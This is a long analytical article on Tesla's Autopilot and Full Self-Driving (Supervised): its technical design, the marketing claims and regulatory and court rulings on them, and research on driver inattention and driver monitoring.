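# Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving: marketing claims, driver supervision, crash data and the value of fleet data

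## What Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are

Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) are Tesla's driver-assistance products. Autopilot, the older and simpler one, holds a car in its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. FSD follows a route through city streets and along highways, stopping at lights, turning, changing lanes and parking. With either one, the driver must watch the road the whole time and take over when the software makes a mistake. Tesla now adds "(Supervised)" to FSD's name, and its support page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* states that the owner remains the driver and that the car is not autonomous. Tesla also runs Robotaxi, a paid ride service in which some cars have nobody at the wheel. Robotaxi's software is closely related to FSD, which is one reason people find it hard to say what an ordinary Tesla can do.

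### Who has to watch the road

The usual scale for classifying such systems has six levels and comes from J3016, a document published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. The levels make more sense as a guide to who must watch the road while the feature is on than as a score.

| Level | What the feature does | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | The human |
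| 1 | Steering or speed control, one at a time | The human |
| 2 | Steering and speed control together | The human |
| 3 | All of the driving, under set conditions | The system, but a human must take over when it asks |
| 4 | All of the driving, under set conditions | The system, with no human needed as a backup |
| 5 | All of the driving, wherever a human could drive | The system |

US regulation separates driving automation systems between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 1 or Level 2 feature is an advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS). A system at Level 3 or above is an automated driving system (ADS), which aims to do the whole driving task itself. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, with different rules for ADAS and ADS. Below Level 5, an ADS drives only within its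 operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its maker designed it. A driverless taxi's domain might be one city's streets in reasonable weather, and it should not drive outside those conditions.

Autopilot and FSD (Supervised) are both Level 2 systems, however well they drive on a given day. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier asking European regulators to exempt FSD (Supervised) from rules it does not fit, gives the fullest argument for this classification. It quotes J3016, under which a level "expresses the design intention for the feature" and the levels do not rank systems by merit or technical sophistication. A system that can drive across a dense city is still Level 2 if its maker intends the driver to supervise it and to complete the task of detecting and responding to objects and events.

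This reading of the standard holds up. It means that a low level is not evidence of bad driving, and a long trip without a mistake is not evidence of a higher level. In principle, a company could move a system from Level 2 to Level 4 without changing the code, by deciding that nobody needs to supervise it and accepting the consequences. Supervision in Tesla's own taxi service already varies by city. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the service runs on FSD (Supervised) with a safety driver, according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), while in Austin, Texas, the company offers rides with no one supervising from the driver's seat.

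Tesla's instructions for FSD as sold clearly require the driver to supervise, and NHTSA also treats it as Level 2. J3016's test of intention is still awkward to apply, because Tesla has said for years that it is aiming at unsupervised driving in the cars its customers already own. J3016 classes a prototype by the level its maker is aiming at, so an engineer in the driver's seat does not turn a driverless test car into a Level 2 car. One could argue on the same basis that FSD is an unfinished ADS with customers as its test drivers.

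### One drive with FSD (Supervised)

An owner first switches the feature on in the car's settings and accepts the user agreements. The driver can then engage it at any speed below 85 mph by tapping "Start Self-Driving" on the touchscreen. Once it is engaged, the label turns blue and a blue line on the display marks the path the car is about to take.

The car then steers, accelerates and brakes along the navigation route. It follows curves, stops at intersections and drives through them, and takes roundabouts, highway ramps and forks. It changes lanes without being asked. It may exceed the posted limit to keep up with traffic, one of the behaviors for which Tesla needed a European exemption. At the destination, it can park in a lot, on the street or in a driveway, or stop at the curb.

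The driver must watch the road throughout an FSD drive. A cabin camera and a sensor that measures the driver's pull on the steering wheel check for attention. Tesla asked European regulators to let the car skip its reminders to hold the wheel as long as the camera can see the driver, so a normal FSD drive can be hands-off. If the driver's attention wanders, the warnings escalate to "Take Over Immediately", and if the driver still doesn't respond, the car slows to a controlled stop.

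The driver can end the drive early by pressing the brake or steering, or on some models by pushing the gear stalk or the right scroll wheel.

Arguments about safety depend heavily on what counts as a crash with the system "engaged". A driver who sees trouble coming and brakes switches the system off, so a count of crashes with the system on at the instant of impact would miss some of the cases that matter most. NHTSA's order therefore covers any crash in which the system was in use at some time in the preceding 30 seconds. Tesla's own published figures use a 5-second window.

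The other word is "intervention", which means that the human took over for any reason. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* describes an example from a trip by the YouTuber Sawyer Merritt. The car had picked a parking space, but Merritt wanted a different one, and tapping it on the screen did nothing. Merritt switched to manual, selected the space and engaged the system again, and the car parked there. Nothing dangerous had happened, but a raw count treats this the same as a driver braking because the car is about to run a red light. The narrower term "critical intervention" covers only takeovers that prevented something serious. Someone still has to judge what would have happened without the takeover, which even the driver who braked can't know.

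### Cameras and computers

FSD (Supervised) uses eight cameras that give it a 360-degree view around the car. Tesla's dossier also lists GPS and inertial sensors, which help determine the car's position and motion. The dossier does not list radar or lidar, the laser scanner that Waymo and most other driverless-taxi companies use to measure distance. The system therefore has to estimate depth and speed from the camera images.

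A computer in the car, built around a chip of Tesla's own design, uses those images to drive the car. The two generations that matter in 2026 are AI3, better known as Hardware 3, which went into cars from 2019, and AI4, which replaced it from 2023. Version 14 of FSD was for AI4, and in 2026 Tesla began giving AI3 owners a reduced build called v14 lite. Tesla describes it as a distillation, which in machine learning means training a smaller model to reproduce the behavior of a larger one.

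Many owners of AI3 cars paid in advance for unsupervised driving, so whether those cars could ever do it is a sore point. Before Tesla's October 2026 earnings call, shareholders voted a question about this into fifth place on their list. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the question presupposed that Tesla had acknowledged the older computer was inadequate, and asked when owners would learn about free upgrades. Tesla skipped it but answered lower-ranked questions.

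### From Autopilot to version 15

Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015 as a software update to cars that already had the sensors. It combined cruise control that adjusts to traffic with automatic steering inside the lane. It was and still is essentially a highway feature, though drivers have used it elsewhere.

In October 2016, Tesla began selling Full Self-Driving Capability as an option on new cars. Buyers paid for something that did not exist yet, and courts and regulators have been examining Tesla's promises about its arrival ever since. For the first four years, the option mostly added conveniences to Autopilot, such as automatic lane changes and parking.

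Tesla released the first version that drove on city streets to a small group of customers in October 2020, under the name FSD Beta. In its dossier, Tesla dates the product's development from that year. The early versions used neural networks to recognize what was on the road and a large body of hand-written code to choose how the car should respond.

Version 12 replaced that arrangement on city streets. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, demonstrated it in 2023, and customers received it in early 2024. It is an end-to-end model, a single network that turns camera images into a driving path and learns from recordings of human drivers rather than from written rules. Tesla tells European regulators that this makes its software a poor fit for their regulations, which assume deterministic rules that an inspector can check one by one. In spring 2024 Tesla also dropped the word "Beta" from the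 name and added "(Supervised)".

Robotaxi opened in Austin in June 2025, at first with a Tesla employee in the passenger seat. By July 2026 Tesla listed the service in seven metropolitan areas. The Bay Area service used safety drivers, while Tesla described the service in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa as unsupervised and still growing. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began paid rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel that it designed for this service.

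Tesla began releasing version 15 of Full Self-Driving to customers' cars on November 21, 2026, and planned a wider release for December, according to *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026). The part of the network that interprets camera images is new, and Tesla also uses it in Robotaxi and in its humanoid robot, Optimus. Tesla says the car is better at spotting potholes, small animals and debris. The display can now show a rendered view of the surrounding street with the car's intended turn or parking spot marked.

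Tesla's headline claim for version 15 is a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions. Nedelea points out that Tesla gave no starting figure. It also didn't specify the driving conditions, so the claim can't be converted into miles without guessing. Faisal cites an estimate by the news site Electrek of roughly 50,000 miles between critical interventions for version 15, which would put version 14 at about 2,000. Both figures depend on Electrek's guess at the starting figure.

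### What is on sale in December 2026

Tesla has mostly dropped Autopilot as a product in North America. In January 2026 it stopped including Autopilot's automatic steering on new cars in the United States and Canada. Adaptive cruise control remains standard, and buyers who want more need FSD. Cars sold earlier keep their existing Autopilot features. In early 2026, Tesla's instructions for turning on FSD (Supervised) still directed owners to a menu labelled "Autopilot".

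FSD (Supervised) costs $99 a month in the United States. Until early 2026 buyers could also pay once and keep it, but Musk announced that this option would end from February, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla Q3 2025*. Tesla had 1.74 million "active FSD subscriptions" in the third quarter of 2026, up 67% in a year, according to the Tencent journalist 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. That count also includes everyone who bought the package outright, so the label is a little misleading. More than three quarters of new Teslas delivered in North America that quarter came with a subscription.

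Outside the United States, Tesla's dossier lists FSD as available in Canada, Mexico, Puerto Rico, China, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea. It may not be fully available in China, because in October 2026 Musk was still being asked when it would properly enter the country. In the European Union, the Netherlands approved the system first. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium followed by July, and Croatia, Slovenia, Czechia and Slovakia by October, bringing the total to nine. Tesla has renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) attributes the change to objections from the German transport ministry.

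No ordinary customer's Tesla may drive unsupervised, even with version 15, which Musk says also runs in the Robotaxis. Schock (2026), in *FSD 15 ist da*, points out that Tesla does not mention autonomous driving in the release notes for that version. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI work, told investors in October 2026 to expect unsupervised driving in customers' cars "somewhere around Q2 next year".

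The Cybercab will be the exception if it arrives on time. In November Tesla began inviting selected private buyers to order one for $29,990 plus a compulsory subscription of $299 a month. Potter's *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory* reports that deliveries are due to start in Austin in December. The car will drive itself only where Robotaxi already operates, in parts of Texas and Florida. As late as October, every Cybercab was still going into Tesla's own fleet, and NHTSA was asking how Tesla could certify that such a car meets federal safety standards.

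A private Cybercab would be the first Tesla whose owner has no duty to watch the road and no means of taking over. The owner has to buy insurance, but Muller (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab*, reviewed the sales agreements and could not establish how Tesla and the owner would divide liability after a crash.

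## What Tesla told buyers and how regulators and courts judged it

In 2016, Tesla told buyers that the cars it was selling would one day drive themselves. At a press conference about new Autopilot hardware on October 19, Elon Musk said every car leaving the factory now had the cameras and computing power for Level 5, the highest level on the SAE driving automation scale. Tesla put a similar sentence on its website and added that the cars would drive "at a safety level substantially greater than that of a human driver". These statements and their dates come from *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in an ongoing customer lawsuit.

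The website sentence stayed up until August 2024, and most of the later legal argument is about it. People make allowances for predictions like Musk's, but the website sentence described the cars as they already were. If it was true, only software was missing, and a customer could reasonably treat the Full Self-Driving option as payment in advance for that software. Thomas LoSavio, who bought a Model S in early 2017, paid $3,000 for the option, on top of $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot, a package of highway and parking features.

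### The video and the dates

Around the same time, Tesla posted a video of a car driving itself while the man behind the wheel does not steer. It opens with the words "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." The video was still on Tesla's website in August 2025.

Ashok Elluswamy, an Autopilot engineer at the time, later described under oath how the team made the video. He testified in 2022 in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Model X hit a highway barrier in 2018 with Autopilot on, and Reuters reported the testimony in January 2023. The car in the video followed a route from Menlo Park to Palo Alto that Tesla had mapped in three dimensions. Human drivers had to take over during test runs, and one car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot while trying to park itself. Elluswamy said that the team wanted to show "what was possible to build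 into the system", and that the video was not meant to show what customers could get in 2016.

That explanation is plausible, and companies often show prototypes. But Tesla didn't tell viewers about the mapping or the failed runs. LoSavio's side brought a claim based on the video alone. Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing the customers' case, dismissed it because the car was driving itself in the film and the video contained no promise for any particular date.

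Musk, on the other hand, did give dates.

| Musk's forecast | When Musk made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A car in New York will come when its owner in Los Angeles summons it | January 2016, "in 2 years" | Tesla's summon feature brings a car across a parking lot |
| A demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York with no human touch, even at the charger | October 2016, for the end of 2017; again in May 2017 and May 2019 | Tesla had not delivered it by August 2025 |
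| More than a million robotaxis on the road | April 2019, for 2020 | Robotaxi opened in June 2025, with a small fleet in one city |
| Unsupervised driving in customers' cars | During 2025, for the end of that year | Still unavailable; Tesla now expects it around the second quarter of 2027 |

Musk's forecast of a coast-to-coast drive became broader as its date slipped. In May 2017 he wrote on Twitter that only software was holding up the drive and that any Tesla built since the previous October would be able to do it. Two years later he wrote that Tesla could have "gamed" the trip the year before, but that when it did the drive in 2019, everyone with Full Self-Driving would be able to do it too. In court, Tesla does not dispute that it has yet to provide this capability. David Moss, a Tesla owner, reported crossing from Los Angeles to South Carolina on FSD (Supervised) around New Year 2026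 without taking over. He still had to watch the road throughout, so the trip fell some way short of what Musk described, but it came much closer than anyone did in 2017.

Musk told investors in April 2019 that the million robotaxis would be customers' own cars, which owners would add to a Tesla ride network after a software update, and that this would happen "next year for sure". Musk has usually hedged such claims with words like "expect" and "hope", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), but he did not hedge this one.

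Tesla also missed its target of unsupervised driving by the end of 2025. Musk then tied the goal to ten billion miles of driving data, and the date for customers' cars moved to the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). Elluswamy's estimate from October 2026 moves the date back again.

### The warnings beside the promises

Tesla gave its customers clear warnings throughout. In the owner's manual, it told drivers using Autosteer to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. When the first customers got FSD Beta in October 2020, Tesla warned in the release notes that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Its current support page for FSD (Supervised) includes the line "Do not become complacent."

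On the page where it sold the option, Tesla also cautioned that self-driving functionality was "dependent upon extensive software validation and regulatory approval", and that approval might vary widely from place to place.

Most of these warnings are about what the car can do today and don't contradict a promise about what it will do later, so a buyer could have believed all of them and still paid for a car they expected to become driverless. Tesla's website also blurred the distinction between present and future abilities by describing the system as designed to make short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla could defend this as a statement of design intent, but a customer reading quickly would probably take it as a description of what the car could already do.

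### The California DMV case

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies to build and sell cars in the state. California's Vehicle Code forbids licensed manufacturers and dealers from advertising with statements that they know, or would know if they took reasonable care, are untrue or misleading. The DMV can suspend or revoke violators' licenses. Since 2023, a separate California law has banned names for partial automation that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous.

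The DMV began investigating Tesla in May 2021, filed a complaint in July 2022 and restated its accusations in November 2023. The accusations concerned the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and the "no action required" sentence. Tesla raised several defences.

One of Tesla's defenses was that it had relied on the DMV's implicit approval, because the department had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016 and had never objected. The argument has some merit, since a regulator that watches a company build a brand for seven years before complaining bears some responsibility for the result. But the buyers who read the advertising never approved anything, and it is hard to see why the DMV's slowness should count against them.

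Tesla also invoked the First Amendment, arguing that California's advertising rules restricted "truthful and nonmisleading" speech. US courts protect advertising as speech, but the Supreme Court's test from *Central Hudson* (1980) excludes misleading advertising. The free-speech defence therefore fails if the names are misleading. The administrative judge asked skeptical questions about the defence at an early hearing, according to MLex's *Tesla's free speech argument against California DMV's false-advertising case questioned*.

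Tesla's third defence was that it had told customers about the system's limits, and that "capability" referred to what the cars would be able to do in the future. In June 2024 the judge refused to dismiss the case on these grounds but did not decide who was right, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024).

After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the judge ruled against Tesla on both names. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* (2026) quotes the decision as calling "Full Self-Driving Capability" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The judge thought "Autopilot" was only ambiguous, since people use the word for aircraft systems that pilots still supervise. But the judge concluded that a reasonable person could believe a car on Autopilot does not need constant attention,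 and placed Tesla's use of the name in "a long but unlawful tradition" of companies exploiting ambiguity. The judge also considered consumer surveys, but the DMV did not have to produce anyone whom the advertising had fooled, because in the judge's view the department may act to prevent deception before it happens.

This reasoning largely defeats the disclosure defence for "Full Self-Driving". A disclaimer can clarify which of two meanings a company intends, but it helps much less if the plain meaning of the product's name is false. The case of "Autopilot" is less clear because the name and the manual could be consistent, and I suspect reasonable judges could differ on it.

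The judge proposed suspending Tesla's California manufacturing and sales licenses for 30 days. Tesla had given no sign that it would drop the Autopilot name without that pressure. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department accepted the findings in December 2025 but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address the "Autopilot" name before the sales suspension took effect. It set no deadline for "Full Self-Driving" because Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to that name.

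Tesla responded to the threat by dropping the Autopilot product in January 2026. On February 17, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licenses. The investigation had begun almost five years earlier.

Meanwhile, in a complaint dated February 13, Tesla had asked the Superior Court of California to overturn the decision, saying that the department had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser. Tesla wants to use both names again. It repeats the argument about delay and adds that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused about whether the car could drive itself unsupervised. The judge had already answered the point about proof, so Tesla needs the court to read the advertising law more narrowly than the judge did. Tesla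 also has a practical reason to want the finding overturned, since it faces a $243 million jury verdict over a fatal Autopilot crash and other crash lawsuits.

### Names outside the United States

In March 2025, three people died in a Xiaomi car that had been on assisted driving seconds before it crashed. In April, Reuters reported, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for driver assistance. Before then, Tesla had already taken "FSD" out of the product's Chinese name and was calling it something closer to "intelligent assisted driving".

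European regulators had an advantage because Tesla needed their approval before it could sell the system. When the Dutch regulator approved FSD (Supervised) in April 2026, it said publicly that a car with the system "is not self-driving". About six months later, Tesla dropped the name in Europe but kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its US site, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). The change undercuts any claim that Tesla needs the old name to explain the product.

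### The customers' class action

LoSavio and several other owners sued Tesla in September 2022, seeking money back for software they said Tesla had sold on false statements. Tesla's lawyers replied that "mere failure to realize a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud". This is fair as a general statement of law, because a missed target is fraud only if the company did not believe in it or had no reasonable basis for it.

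The defence partly succeeded. In May 2024 Judge Lin dismissed the warranty claims but let the fraud, negligence and related consumer claims proceed on two statements: that the cars had the necessary hardware, and that a Tesla would drive itself across the country within about a year. Tesla's argument that the coast-to-coast drive was only an aspiration did not get the claims over that statement dismissed at that stage.

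The next dispute was over who could sue. A class action lets one customer sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, but a judge has to certify the class first. If the class seeks money, the questions its members share must outweigh those that need a separate answer for each person.

In August 2025 Lin certified two such classes of people who had paid for Full Self-Driving and had either bought the car in California or lived there. One covered October 20, 2016 to May 19, 2017. The other ran from then until July 31, 2024, but included only customers who had opted out of arbitration. Advocate Magazine's *Litigating autopilot products-liability cases against Tesla* explains that Tesla has put an arbitration clause in its purchase agreements since 2017, and that buyers who want to keep the right to a trial have to write to the company to opt out. Presumably most never did, so the classes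 left out a large share of buyers of the same product. Lin also certified a class seeking an order about Tesla's future advertising.

Lin rejected the disclosure defence for the hardware statement. A customer could believe both that the car had the right hardware and that the software would arrive only after regulators approved it, so the caveat about approval did not cancel the promise. The manuals described what the car could do at the time. Some customers testified that they took the hardware statement for sales talk, but the legal test is what a reasonable buyer would think.

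The approval caveat also caused Tesla some trouble. When Tesla argued that many of the customers' claims were too old, Lin answered that a court could decide for all the customers together whether the caveat had lulled them into blaming regulators for the delay. LoSavio had evidence that Tesla had never applied for permission to deploy a Level 3 or higher car in California.

The classes failed over the question of who had seen the promise. Lin inferred that almost anybody spending thousands of dollars on the package would have read about it on Tesla's website, because Tesla has no independent dealers and does little conventional advertising. Tesla disputed this with traffic figures showing that over 11 million people visited the site in December 2019 and only about 14,000 of them opened the Autopilot page. Lin pointed out that most visitors to a car company's website are not there to buy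 Full Self-Driving, that the figures were missing some months, and that they left out the Model S and Model X pages, which had also carried the statement for a time.

The coast-to-coast forecast failed on the same question even before Lin. Musk had made it four times, and the 2017 tweet drew about 300 engagements. Nobody showed that the forecast had ever appeared on Tesla's website.

On October 16, 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the certification of the hardware classes too. They held that there were too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen, and that the plaintiffs could not show that every class member had been exposed to the statement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Losavio v. Tesla Inc. Ninth Circuit* (2026) had supported Tesla, arguing that the law rules out a class with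 substantial numbers of people who never saw the statement. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the panel "did not fully appreciate the unique circumstances here", according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

Lin's inference seems right about a typical buyer. It is much less certain to hold for nearly all of them, since some will have bought the package on a friend's advice or after watching a few videos. The problem would hardly have come up if Tesla had printed the sentence on a box that every buyer saw.

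The appeals court did not decide whether the hardware statement was false, and the case is still pending. But Lin had observed that class members had little reason to sue alone, because the sums were small compared with the cost of a lawsuit. In practice, losing class status may well end the case for most of these customers.

Investors have had less success in court than customers. On December 2, 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit accusing Tesla and Musk of deceiving shareholders about the technology and its safety record (Perera, 2025, *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech*). The judges found that the investors had not pleaded any false statement they could sue over. US securities law also protects many forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, so a missed target date is a poor basis for a shareholder suit.

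### Owners with older computers

Tesla argues in the customers' case that the cars have the necessary hardware and that the software is still in development, according to Top Class Actions (2025). Tesla's own treatment of the hardware makes the hardware claim hard to defend for the older cars.

Tesla told people who bought cars from October 2016 that the hardware for full self-driving was already installed, but the computers turned out to be too weak. From 2019 Tesla replaced them with Hardware 3, at no charge for people who had bought Full Self-Driving outright. When it introduced a monthly subscription in 2021, it asked owners of the early cars to pay $1,500 for the new computer before they could subscribe, and cut the price to $1,000 after they complained.

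Hardware 3 later became outdated as well. On the fourth-quarter 2024 earnings call, Musk acknowledged that Tesla would have to upgrade the Hardware 3 computers of customers who had bought Full Self-Driving. He called the work "painful and difficult" and said he was "kind of glad" that not many people had bought the package. Almost two years later, these owners have a reduced version of the software, v14 lite, and no date for a computer upgrade.

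With that remark, Musk came close to conceding that the 2016 statement was false for those cars. LoSavio's lawyers made a broader argument because they wanted one piece of evidence to cover every buyer. Their expert, Vince Socci, testified that none of the hardware versions has sensors that perform well enough in bad weather, which would make the statement false for cars with the newer AI4 computer too. Tesla offered no expert to rebut this. The argument has since become harder to make, because Tesla now carries passengers in Austin in cars without lidar and with nobody in the driver's seat. Good performance in one city's weather doesn't show what Level 5 would need, but it suggests the case about Hardware 3 is much stronger than the case about AI4.

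The plaintiffs' claim to a full refund is also open to dispute. They argue that Tesla delivered nothing it could honestly market as safe and reliable self-driving, but Lin noted that most California federal courts subtract the value of what the buyer received. An owner who has used FSD (Supervised) every day for years has received something of value, even if it isn't what Tesla promised.

Tesla's switch to subscriptions ended such advance payments, most recently $8,000, and Electrek sees that as a way for Tesla to detach itself from the promise of unsupervised driving. Subscribers pay for what the software does now and can cancel if it disappoints them. Buyers who paid in advance still have the earlier promise, and Tesla will have to modify cars with Hardware 3 before it can keep that promise to their owners.

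## How drivers misuse supervised automation and how the car monitors them

Tesla answers most complaints about Autopilot and FSD (Supervised) by citing the driver's responsibility. The company tells owners to keep watching and to take over when something goes wrong, so after a crash with the system engaged, it can often point to a driver who did neither. Misuse means using a feature in a way its maker has warned against, such as reading messages on the highway or running Autopilot on a country road with stop signs. Researchers who study how people work with machines saw a similar problem decades earlier in radar rooms and control rooms.

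### Why people stop watching

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force noticed that radar operators missed more submarines as a shift went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this and published the results in 1948. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The jumps were easy to see, but watching for something that rarely happened wore the volunteers down.

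Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that engineers automate a task because people are unreliable at it, then leave a person to monitor the machine and step in when it fails, which people do even less reliably.

Each mile without a mistake makes the next one seem safer, which gives drivers another reason to look away. A 2021 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) filmed 20 volunteers as they drove cars with driver assistance for a month. Those using Volvo's Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed together, were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. Once they were used to the system, they were also about 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. The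 study was small, but it followed the same people over time, so a difference between careful and careless drivers can't explain the change.

Morando and colleagues (2021) at MIT found a similar pattern in Teslas. They modeled where drivers looked around 290 moments when the drivers switched Autopilot off on the highway in ordinary driving. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time, and they did not compensate with longer looks at the road in between. Their most frequent off-road glances were down or toward the center screen, mostly for things unrelated to driving, and 22% of those lasted more than two seconds. A car at 65 mph covers about 190 feet in two seconds.

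Drivers also need time to take back control. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume driving when an automated car asked them to in a non-emergency. When they had been reading, they took between about 3.2 and 21 seconds, with a higher median. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize after a takeover. People would presumably react faster in an emergency, but these simulated cars warned the driver, whereas a Level 2 system can make a mistake without detecting it and so give no warning.

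Supervising the software becomes harder as it improves, because few people will stay ready for years to prevent a rare mistake. On Electrek's rough estimate of 2,000 miles between critical interventions for version 14 of FSD, a typical American driver covering 13,000 miles a year would need to make one about every eight weeks. At the estimated 50,000 miles for version 15, the driver would need to make one in nearly four years.

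A system that fails less often can still be safer even if drivers watch it less closely. The rate of serious events is roughly the rate of software failures multiplied by the share of those failures that drivers miss. If failures become 25 times rarer, drivers would have to miss 25 times as large a share to cancel the gain, which is possible only if they were missing less than 4% to begin with. They probably were, since missing 4% on version 14 would have meant a serious event every 50,000 miles. Growing inattention could therefore cancel the whole improvement in principle, but it would have to be severe.

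### What drivers think the car can do

Some misuse starts with a misunderstanding. In a survey that IIHS published in 2019, researchers gave more than 2,000 drivers only the names of driver-assistance systems and asked what they thought was safe to do while using them. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four names, such as Nissan's "ProPILOT Assist". Six percent thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others. The respondents were members of the public rather than Tesla owners, so the survey measures what the name suggests to people who haven't read the manual.

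Even many regular users of these systems are comfortable treating their car as self-driving. IIHS surveyed about 600 of them for a study published in 2022, and 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% of those with Autopilot and 12% of those with ProPILOT Assist said they were. Super Cruise's high percentage is evidence against blaming the problem mainly on Tesla's naming. Super Cruise has a fairly modest name and monitors the driver's face with a camera, but it also allows hands-free driving, which may shape people's view of the system more than any name does.

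In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought an Autopilot car could drive itself. That is a small minority, but among the drivers of the roughly two million Autopilot cars on US roads, it would be a lot of people. The confusion extends well beyond Tesla. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) cites a study in which between 27% and 79% of consumers misunderstood the limits of various crash-avoidance features.

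### How a Tesla checks on its driver

Driver monitoring is supposed to make up for these weaknesses. Tesla first used a steering-wheel sensor that measures torque, or turning force, and treats a slight pull as a sign that somebody is holding the wheel. If the sensor detects no pull for a while, the display flashes a reminder to pull lightly on the wheel, and then the car beeps. A driver who ignores all the warnings is locked out of the feature for the rest of the drive, which owners call a strikeout.

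Steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of attention because a driver can tug at the wheel without looking up. It also doesn't reliably show whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, since hands resting evenly may apply no net torque, while a weight hung on one side does. AgriNews (2023) notes that some drivers found the system easy to fool. In 2021, Consumer Reports engineers used a weighted chain to get a Model Y to drive around a test track with nobody in the driver's seat.

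In a study published in 2024, IIHS examined what ordinary drivers learn from these reminders. Fourteen people new to Autopilot drove a Model 3 for a month, covering more than 12,000 miles with the system on. They set off 3,858 attention warnings, about half of them while they had at least one hand on the wheel, and usually responded within about three seconds by nudging it. Over the month, they did more things unrelated to driving around the time of the warnings and took their hands off the wheel again sooner after each one. They had learned to give the sensor the input it required, and IIHS's president, David Harkey, observed that people will nudge the wheel if that is what they are trained to do.

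In 2021 Tesla added a second check, using the cabin camera above the windshield to see whether the driver was looking at the road. Cars without the camera still rely on steering-wheel torque. Since 2024 Tesla has relied mainly on the camera during FSD drives, so a driver whose eyes it can see gets no reminders to hold the wheel. This was arguably an improvement, since it replaced a bad measure of attention with a better one, but its effectiveness now depends on how long the software lets drivers look away from the road.

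Tesla then began to tolerate more driver inattention. In November 2025 Musk told shareholders that the company was almost comfortable letting people text while the car drove. A month later, when someone asked on X whether the latest version allowed it, Musk answered that it did, "depending on context of surrounding traffic". Texting at the wheel is illegal in almost every US state, even when a driver-assistance system is on. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist, had already complained in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025) that the monitoring lets FSD stay on when the driver isn't paying attention. He also wrote that drunk people were using FSD to get home, though he calls the evidence for this anecdotal, and nobody has published a good count.

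In its 2026 dossier for European regulators, Tesla asked permission for the car to start maneuvers such as lane changes even when the monitoring system has just flagged the driver as distracted. To support the request, Tesla reports that of 513 million FSD lane changes in North America, 2.5% came within seven seconds after a driver-monitoring warning, and 0.6% followed a request to look at the road. Tesla interprets this as evidence of "high driver attentiveness".

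The conclusion doesn't follow from the figure. A warning appears when the driver crosses a threshold that Tesla sets, so a more lenient threshold would produce fewer warnings with the same drivers. The figure also leaves out drivers who have learned to look up just often enough to avoid a warning. Even so, 2.5% of 513 million is almost 13 million lane changes that began shortly after the monitor had flagged the driver as inattentive.

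Tesla also reports 67% fewer fatigue events on highways with FSD than with manual driving, and says over 90% of drivers in its European tests checked a mirror, window or screen before the car crossed a lane line. But the European drivers were testing for Tesla's engineering fleet and probably knew that somebody would review their behavior. The fatigue result is more interesting because it concerns customers. It could mean that FSD makes long drives less tiring, but it could also reflect who uses FSD and when. Tesla acknowledges in the same dossier that it can't rule out that kind of bias in its fleet data.

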